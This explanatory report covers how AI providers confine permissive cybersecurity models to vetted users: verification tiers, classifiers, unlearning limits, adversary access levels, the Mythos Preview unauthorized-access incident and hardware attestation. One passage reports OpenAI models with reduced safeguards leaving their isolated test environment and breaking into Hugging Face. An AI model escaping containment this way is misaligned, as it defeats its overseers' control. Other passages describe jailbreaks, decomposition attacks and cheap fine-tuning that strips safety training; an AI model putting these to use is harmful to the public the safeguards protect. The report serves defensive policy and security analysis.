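# Technical means of restricting a permissive AI model to authorized use

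## What it means to tie a permissive model to an authorized setting

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including requests for help breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. Some professionals have good reason to make similar requests. Security teams attack their own employers' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, and vaccine researchers need detailed answers about viruses. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer some vetted users a permissive variant, which is a model, or a configuration of one, that answers requests the generally available version refuses or blocks. The technical problem is to keep that variant inside its authorized context, meaning the users, machines and purposes the developer approved it for.

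Suppose a provider has a model that does offensive security work, which means finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. The public version refuses this work. The provider has vetted a power company's team of twelve, who test the company's control systems by attacking them, and has agreed to give the team the permissive version. The authorized setting is those twelve people using the company's machines to test the company's own systems. Everyone else should keep getting the public version.

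One model can't reliably judge each request by its content, because a request to find a way into a particular server reads the same whether the power company's team or an extortion gang typed it. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a system deciding on content alone will turn away some legitimate users and serve some harmful ones, wherever the developer draws the line. Anyone can type that they work for a power company, so reliable information about who is asking has to come from outside the conversation. In a September 2026 assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic reported that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

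### The parts of the system

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that they determine how the model prioritizes different aspects of its input. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model and train it further. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes their models open-weight. The provider in the invented case keeps its weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet.

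Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the developer wants. It adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse requests, and can also use it to remove refusals. In April 2026, OpenAI used it to reduce refusals in GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often.

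An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior without altering the original weights. An operator can attach or remove it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) points out that LoRA adapters, a common type, are small enough to share easily. The provider could train an adapter on answered security requests and attach it only when the power company's team connects.

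A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's conversation to set the model's role and rules. For example, the system prompt for ChatGPT's former optional "Nerdy" personality, partly reproduced in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Changing a system prompt does not change the model's weights, so a provider can use different prompts for different customers.

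Output classifiers are separate AI systems that check what the main model produces and can block it. Many providers run similar classifiers on users' requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they sometimes flag harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

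A provider can build a permissive variant from any of these parts, and the choice affects what a thief could steal. Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the later pair in the same way. If two versions share their weights and differ only in the classifiers around them, a thief who copied the weights from either version would get the same model without the classifiers. If the provider made the variant by fine-tuning, its permissiveness is in its weights, so a thief who copied them would get that too.

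### Access, willingness and knowledge

A safeguard can limit who can use the model, which requests it answers, or what it knows. The provider can limit access by requiring users to log in as members of the power company's team. It can limit answers by training the public version to refuse, or by adding classifiers, which block answers without changing the model. To limit knowledge, the provider would have to make sure that the public version cannot exploit software at all, for instance through data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

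A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to fulfil it, though people easily mistake the refusal for missing knowledge. Suppose a member of the public gives the public version a piece of server software and asks for help securing it. The model finds a flaw, explains what an attacker could do with it and writes a fix. The same person then asks for a program that exploits the flaw, and the model refuses. The weights are the same for both requests, and the model has just described the flaw correctly. Its training has only changed how it responds to requests for exploits. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals and classifiers as behavioral layers "on top of knowledge the model still has".

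The low cost of undoing refusals also suggests that safety training leaves a model's abilities in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. That is far too little to teach a model a new field, so the abilities must already have been there. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive those capabilities. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly includes models whose developers have added safeguards against dangerous uses in its definition of dual-use models.

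Unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model, is difficult, and Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods mask the knowledge they target. Roland and colleagues tested one such method, MaxEnt, on models with 800 million weights. After they fine-tuned the treated model on the restricted material, as an attacker would, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on everything. They concluded that MaxEnt suppresses capabilities without removing them. Models that had never seen the material resisted this fine-tuning much better. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a trade-off between existing methods. Those that delete knowledge tend to make a model's outputs unstable, while those that train the model to refuse remain vulnerable to attack.

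Even perfect removal would not solve the provider's problem, because the power company's team needs the knowledge removed from the public version. The provider would need a second model for the team, and Roland and colleagues consider training several frontier models prohibitively expensive. They propose instead to confine the restricted knowledge to parts of one model that an operator can delete. Removing security knowledge would also make the model less useful to ordinary programmers, because it could not repair flaws it could not recognize.

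Controlling access avoids this difficulty, but providers usually grant access to whole models and whole accounts, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker in every area. The power company's team doesn't need advanced virology, but a single "trusted customer" setting might enable that too.

### Unauthorized access and leakage

Restricting a permissive variant to its authorized context can fail in two ways. Unauthorized access means someone outside the context uses the permissive variant or obtains its weights, as when a former member of the power company's team logs in with a password that still works. Leakage means the permissive behavior or restricted knowledge appears in responses to someone who isn't authorized to receive it, as when an ordinary subscriber asks the public version for an exploit and gets one.

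In April 2026, unauthorized users appear to have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced for a limited group of organizations. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private online chat gained use of the model on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They kept using it, though not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's source (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model malfunctioned. It was available to about 40 companies, and David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands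 of people there could probably reach it. His number is a guess, but it shows how many more people an authorized setting can include than a list of approved organizations suggests.

One well-documented example of leakage in a commercial product involves a harmless habit. While training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. It applied those rewards only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. However, when OpenAI tracked the habit during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words even more often. OpenAI's explanation is that outputs containing the habit ended up in later training data.

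The provider might choose an arrangement close to OpenAI's with the goblins. It would reward permissive answers only under a system prompt reserved for the power company's team and expect the behavior to stay there. Goblins are only an analogy for exploit code, though, and OpenAI was not trying to contain them. In experiments with bad behavior, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) found that models could pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt merely resembled their training material.

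The provider can end most unauthorized access by cancelling a login, if the weights have not left its servers. Cancelling the team's logins does nothing about leakage, because the people who encounter it are using the public version through their own valid accounts. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, count as leakage when they work on the public version. Fine-tuning that removes that version's refusals also counts, since the person doing it never used the permissive variant.

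### Five levels of adversary access

How well a safeguard works depends on what the adversary already has. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies attackers this way, with categories including users who can only send prompts, people who can supply fine-tuning data or adapters, and insiders with privileged access. Five levels of access matter for a permissive variant, and they are the standard for judging every safeguard discussed below.

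| Adversary's access | What the adversary can do | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send requests to the public version | Weights, system prompt, classifiers, logs and the account |
| A stolen or shared credential | Use the permissive variant as if authorized | The same, once it notices the misuse |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Submit examples and use the resulting model | The weight files, the screening of examples and the account |
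| A copy of the weights | Run and retrain the model privately | Only the changes it made to the weights beforehand |
| Physical control of the hardware | Inspect and tamper with the machine that runs the model | Protections in the processor, and any decryption keys it has not handed over |

An adversary who can only send prompts has to get past refusals and classifiers while the provider can monitor the attempts. Anthropic ran a public bounty on Fable 5's classifiers, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks probably can't be prevented completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. To help catch them, it keeps 30 days of traffic from its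 most capable models.

Someone who steals a credential can use the model without the safeguards that the provider has switched off for the credential's owner. The Mythos Preview group reportedly had roughly this kind of access, through a contractor. A member of the power company's team also has this access, and could use the permissive variant against another company's network. An identity check alone would not catch this misuse, because the login is genuine and the person is on the list.

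Some providers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it by uploading examples, which the provider uses to train the model on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a closed model through such a service. The provider can at least screen the examples and withdraw the resulting model. The paper also notes that removal is far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public.

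Once an adversary has a copy of the weights, logins and classifiers no longer matter. The adversary writes the system prompt and can fine-tune the model unobserved. Developers have tried to build safeguards into the weights that survive this, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed them. Withholding knowledge from the model during training can still help, as can tamper resistance, which is the amount of further training needed to remove a safeguard or restore a withheld capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends judging the worst case for an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The same test applies to any model whose weights someone might steal.

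The power company might want to run the permissive variant in its own building, for example if it keeps its control systems off the internet. The provider's software would then run on a machine that other people can open. The weights may be encrypted on disk, but the processor has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever physically controls the machine can try to extract them there. An insider at a data center that the provider rents would be in much the same position.

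## Verified accounts and wider permissions on the provider's servers

OpenAI and Anthropic control their permissive variants mainly through customer accounts. The weights stay on the provider's servers, or on those of a cloud company that resells the model, and customers only send requests. Each request from the power company's team would carry a credential, such as a login or an API key (a secret string that identifies a program's account). The server looks up what the account may do, then applies fewer safeguards or passes the request to a different model.

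### Relaxed classifiers and separately tuned models

A provider can widen an account's permissions by relaxing the classifiers around a model that everyone shares. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early example. Anthropic had added classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it exempted some manually vetted users whose work required such help. OpenAI later did something similar for cybersecurity. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), vetted users of GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from classifiers but use the same model as everyone else.

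The other way is to train a separate model and serve it only to approved accounts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that model refuses less and can do work the company had not offered before, such as analyzing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI trained the model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

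In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models for US national security agencies, and said they refuse less when working with classified information. OpenAI takes applications from governments for its security program, and in November 2026 it gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

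When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, it wrote a set of requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing logins and combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often different model configurations answered. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, answered 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% after OpenAI removed the classifiers. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on this test therefore came from its own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% of the requests, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%.

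The test covered only advanced requests, and classifiers matter more in ordinary defensive work. In one of OpenAI's examples from May, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a program that demonstrates a published flaw. The standard configuration blocks or declines the request, while the one for vetted users writes the program. When the user then asks to try it on a live server, the configuration for vetted users declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

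On these results, someone who stole access to Sol without its classifiers would still meet the model's own refusals on advanced requests, while someone who stole access to GPT-5.6-Cyber would meet very few refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber is more willing than Sol but not better at every task. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks the model's reports were sometimes too short.

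### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme that relaxes the company's cybersecurity safeguards for verified professionals. The scheme had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, each covering the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | None by default |
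| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access, even though Anthropic gives power grids as an example of what that tier is for. The power company's twelve testers would have to list the work that Red Team Access does not let them do and show that they have authority to test such systems. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

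The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. Those for biology stay in place in every tier, so approval would not give the power company's team access to advanced virology.

Access also depends on a record that Anthropic can check. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access has to document its employer's security program, name its leader and give its approximate size. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and show its skill through professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Approval covers a single Anthropic account, so a company with several accounts must apply for each.

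The user limits restrict the two higher tiers to teams of known size. A customer can add people later without reapplying, but only from the team named in its application. For API customers, every account administrator also counts toward the limit, presumably because administrators can give themselves access. A customer that exceeds its limit loses the permission everywhere until its user count is back within the limit. The power company's twelve testers and a few administrators could fit in either tier.

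Within the account, an administrator has to switch the permission on for particular people. API customers assign it to a workspace, a subdivision of the account with its own members, and cannot use the default workspace that ordinary traffic goes through. Enterprise customers assign it to a role. Anthropic advises them to treat it like any other privileged access and leave most employees without it. Smaller businesses on the Team plan can give Defense Access only to everyone or no one.

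The credential rules limit how long a stolen credential stays useful. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. Starting December 15, 2026, it will require a login method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, and will no longer accept API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a short-lived token. The two higher tiers already require API customers to turn keys off. Once keys are off, one copied from an old file would be useless, but an employee could still log in and let someone else use the model.

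Red Team Access also requires company email accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. These requirements tie the permission to the customer's staff and equipment, but Anthropic relies on the customer's word that they are met, which is much weaker than proof from the hardware of which machine is running.

Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, which it uses to look for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models are exempt, provided they use the program internally. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, under a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this system as a combination of zero data retention and automated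 monitoring. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organizations with an exemption can use the program there.

The permission normally covers only the organization that applied. A security firm that wants to use the permission for clients needs separate approval for each service. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients can receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm can also apply to build the model into a defensive product, if the product's users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. Such a product would extend the permission to people Anthropic had not vetted.

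### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. From the start, OpenAI aimed at a larger group than Anthropic did. In April, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

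Since August the program has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and mostly relaxes the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red is for offensive testing and adds the separately tuned models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of high refusal rates across the leading models.

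The permission is active for less of the time than Anthropic's. After approval, an administrator must still enable it for a user or project, and someone must then turn it on for the request. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it is off by default, according to OpenAI's help page. A tester at the power company could leave it off while writing ordinary code, so that the standard safeguards would still apply to a mistake or a malicious instruction in that code.

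For its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. API requests must also come from an approved internet address, which ties the permission to a network as well as an account. An API key that someone took home would not work there. Individual members have had to use physical security keys since September 1, 2026.

OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about use in products for customers. Members may use Daybreak only for internal work, and companies that want to build it into something they sell have to join a separate partner program, which includes Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's data retention rules are formally looser, since it treats retention separately from approval. But in April it warned that its permissive models might not be available to customers whose data it does not retain. It was particularly concerned about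 access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less of who is asking and why.

The two companies' policies have moved closer together since April. Anthropic now offers its Mythos models to individuals with Defense Access, under that tier's safeguards. OpenAI has become more cautious with its strongest general models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Daybreak Red to reduce them on GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

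### The case for graded access

Wybitul set out the reasoning behind such programs in 2025. Because a request's content cannot supply the needed information about the user, he proposes that the provider define categories of risk, such as advanced virology, and train classifiers to recognize when an answer falls into one of them. The provider would then check whether the user has the verification that category requires.

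In his initial version, most answers need no verification. Answers in advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity require proof of an institutional affiliation, through a work email address and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for the institution. If the classifier places an answer in a restricted category with high confidence, the system refuses an unverified user and states which verification is missing. In borderline cases the model continues, and the provider logs the exchange for later review. Verified users get their answers without interruption, and the provider logs those exchanges too. The system still refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

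This would help against decomposition attacks, in which someone breaks a dangerous request into technical questions that each look harmless. A provider that judges each question by its harm must either answer most of them or refuse many honest users. Under Wybitul's scheme, the questions would still count as advanced virology, so an unverified user would get no answers to any of them. The scheme also follows the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that users should have only the access their tasks require. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) similarly states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

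Wybitul acknowledges that this approach would harm privacy and fairness, and he expects false alarms. The unfairness is clear in cybersecurity, where independent researchers find many flaws but have no institution to vouch for them. Both companies go further than his initial proposal by admitting individuals to their defensive tiers, but they reserve the offensive tiers for organizations.

Graded access is also less effective if attackers can get the same help from other models without such restrictions. In June 2026 more than 100 security experts and executives asked the US government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, which they described as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them already used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. If they are right, an attacker denied a permissive variant may work somewhat more slowly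 but still be able to do most of the same things.

### Establishing identity and purpose

A provider can grade access only by what it has checked about its users. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all its customers to comply. A likely reason is that it could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. An ordinary subscription does not establish nationality, and even the Cyber Verification Program accepts a driver's license, which doesn't usually show citizenship.

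Verification systems can also malfunction. In August 2026 OpenAI corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected and apologized. It told the users it had emailed that they would have to verify again under its current rules and might not regain access. Keeping the model on its own servers let OpenAI withdraw access it had already granted, which it could not have done if users had copies of the weights.

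The provider checks an organization more closely than the people in it. Anthropic verifies the power company's legal name, address and registration, as well as the person who applies. The power company's administrators then decide which colleagues get access, and the power company is responsible for background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, which leaves little time to look closely at anyone.

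Purpose is harder to establish than identity. Wybitul describes a user's credentials as a proxy for the context of a request, but a virologist's affiliation does not show why the virologist is asking. For evidence of purpose, providers ask applicants to describe their work, accept limits on it and confirm that they have permission for each test. But the model receives little of this information when a request arrives. In OpenAI's example with the live server, GPT-5.5-Cyber is given only the server's address, and nothing in the conversation proves that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about "what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized".

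A provider could add that information by letting customers register their systems in advance and blocking attacks on anything else. OpenAI recommends that customers do something similar by specifying which systems and actions are in scope when they set up the software that runs the model. Because the customer sets these limits, they protect better against the model's mistakes than against a dishonest customer. Both companies rely on monitoring what verified users do to catch dishonesty.

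### The Mythos Preview incident

Account-based permission also assumes that credentials stay with the people who received them. The best-known failure of this assumption is the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* counts twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organizations.

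SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one of the outsiders who got in that day worked at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that member's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. They proved their access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source, the only one for this claim, said that they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. No account suggests that they obtained any weights.

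The access lasted at least two weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that the group had used the model regularly since the announcement. Two days later Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. Anthropic was still investigating and said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

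Because Anthropic had extended its trust to a contractor, the restriction was only as strong as the contractor's control over its staff and systems. The limited list of Glasswing partners offered no protection against failures in that control. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of the security company Acalvio, concluded from the incident that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture", but this is too sweeping, since a server that rejects invalid credentials does enforce a restriction.

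The incident also shows that monitoring for attacks can miss unauthorized users. The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice it, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes its use of the model as harmless. To detect the group, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to notice that the wrong people were using the account, for instance because of a login from an unfamiliar device or location.

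Anthropic had considered this kind of failure a year earlier in its 2025 safeguards report, which lists the possibility that someone seeking help with a weapon could win approval as a trusted customer or steal such a customer's API key. The company judged this unlikely because it vetted these customers, monitored their use and watched for leaked keys. The incident makes that judgment look less secure but does not refute it, since the Mythos group was not after weapons and came in through a contractor. The group had regular use of a restricted model for at least two weeks, and Anthropic had expected a would-be weapon maker to need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months.

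Some of the rules now in force would have made the group's task harder. Keys that expire after a week would have forced it to keep asking its member for new ones, and a list of approved internet addresses would have stopped it from using those keys on its own computers. Neither rule would stop an insider willing to run requests for friends from a company machine. The published rules apply to customers, so they would have helped in April only if Anthropic had held its contractors to similar rules.

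### What the model does after the check

An account check controls who may start a permissive model, but not what the model then does. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test left their isolated setting and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Running such tests without the usual safeguards is standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

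Stricter user verification would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the test itself. The relevant protection is a limit on what the model can reach. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to the open internet or sensitive systems. Customers who follow this advice isolate the work on their own machines, where OpenAI can't inspect the isolation.

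## Hardware attestation and what it proves

A provider that lets a customer run a permissive variant on the customer's own machines gives up most of the controls described so far. If the power company hosted the variant in its own building, the provider could at least request an attestation from the company's server before sending it any weights. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the server's chip and the software running on it.

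Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator. Current server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) this way, using features called TDX on Intel and SEV-SNP on AMD. The protected machine is called a confidential virtual machine. The operator can still start it and shut it down, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the server's own operating system never has the keys to its memory.

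### How a remote party checks a machine

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the check works on an Intel server. In this example, the provider is checking the power company's server.

1. The provider sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The answer has to include the nonce, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
2. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software by computing a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the software changes. It records the machine's initial state in one register and later components, such as the operating system's kernel, in others. Software can add to these later registers but can't reset them. Each addition replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new component together, so a program that loads late can't erase the record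 of what loaded before it.
3. The processor puts the measurements into a report, together with up to 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies, which can include the nonce.
4. A small protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from the same server and signs it. A second Intel program vouches for the enclave's signing key, using a key unique to that processor, and Intel has issued a certificate for the processor's key. The provider can follow this chain of signatures from the report back to Intel's root key, which it already trusts.
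5. The provider verifies the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurements with its policy, a list of the software and settings it accepts. If everything matches, it can release the key that decrypts the weights.

Any party can verify a signed report, and that party defines the checks, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*. Intel does not decide what counts as acceptable, so a provider with a careless policy could receive a valid attestation from a machine running software with known flaws.

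AMD's chips contain a separate security processor that writes and signs the report, and the signature chains to AMD's root key. As Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD also ties the signing key to the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. To derive the key, the chip hashes a secret root value repeatedly, with more repetitions for older firmware. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, someone who breaks into old firmware and takes its key should be unable to compute the key for a newer version. Unlike Intel's measurements, AMD's cover only the launch and not the components that load afterwards.

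### Adding the graphics processor

Large language models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), so attesting only the main processor would leave out the hardware that holds the weights while the model runs. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, beginning with the H100, have a confidential mode in which they protect their memory and produce their own attestation reports. According to Intel (2026), a GPU still depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data it receives, so it is not a complete trusted environment by itself.

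Intel's attestation service checks the processor and GPU together. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from both chips and sends it to Intel, which verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA. NVIDIA compares the GPU's report with "golden measurements", its reference values for authentic drivers and firmware. Intel then combines both results in one signed token, which can cover up to eight GPUs. Customers therefore depend on both companies' services. If NVIDIA's is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and a model that needs one to start cannot run until the service returns. Customers can run part of NVIDIA's check locally, but they still need its reference values and certificate records.

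The processor and the GPU also exchange keys and encrypt the link between them. According to Asad and Grunseid, NVIDIA's B200 encrypts the data passing between the two chips, the commands sent to the GPU and the traffic among several GPUs. In a well-configured system, the encryption slows the model by about 1–3%.

Intel's sample attestation token gives each GPU's hardware model and unique identifier, and records that debugging is off, secure startup is on, the certificates are valid, and the driver and firmware versions match NVIDIA's references. The GPU entries contain nothing about the user, the location or the language model. NVIDIA likewise presents GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

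### What a valid attestation establishes

| Question about the power company's server | What a standard attestation shows |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Yes, if the signatures chain to the manufacturer's root key |
| Which software started? | The exact versions, for every component that the measurements cover |
| How is the machine configured? | Settings such as whether debugging is off and which firmware is installed |
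| Who is sending requests? | Nothing |
| What are the requests for? | Nothing |
| Where is the machine, and who can open it? | Nothing |
| How will the model behave? | Nothing, although the software can be set up to measure the weight files |

The provider can use attestation to help restrict who uses the model by building its own access rules into the software. It could write a serving program that accepts requests only from people who log in with one of the twelve testers' security keys, and put that program's hash in its policy. A valid attestation would then show that the program enforcing the rule was running, but not that the person holding the security key was its owner.

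A user's purpose is as hard to verify with trusted hardware as it is with accounts, because the program still has to rely on what people tell it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for programs that fetch information from the web. Trusted hardware can guarantee that a program got its weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. Similarly, it could guarantee that the program had looked for a signed permission to test a system, but not that the tester would stay within it.

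### Extending attestation to the model

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) try to fill in the last row of the table with property attestation, in which the verifier determines whether a machine has some property and not just which files it runs. A trusted authority publishes reference values for the property, and the verifier checks whether the attested measurements are among them.

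One system runs an operation on a model inside a confidential virtual machine and hashes the operation, its inputs and its outputs. It adds these hashes and the GPU's attestation to the report that the processor signs. The operations include pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions, and the owner doesn't have to reveal the model or the data to the verifier. Large training sets don't fit in protected memory, and training software reads them in random order from an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter them. The system hashes each record as it is read and combines the hashes so that the order doesn't affect the result. On an Intel TDX server with an NVIDIA H100, the system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

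With hardware attestation, the provider could confirm that the power company's server had loaded the approved weights rather than a further fine-tuned copy. It could also get evidence that these weights had produced a particular score on a refusal test. This evidence would be only as informative as the test, since a model can pass and still comply with a jailbreak that the test didn't include. An attested chat session proves which model wrote a reply, but not that the person who received it was authorized to.

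### Evidence of where the machine stands

An ordinary attestation from a guarded data center looks the same as one from a private workshop. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, illustrates this with Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone can run it on a suitable Intel server at home. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from Google because Google adds no signature of its own. Microsoft's Azure does add a signature, but Intel's initial measurement on Azure covers a layer of Microsoft's software, not the customer's system.

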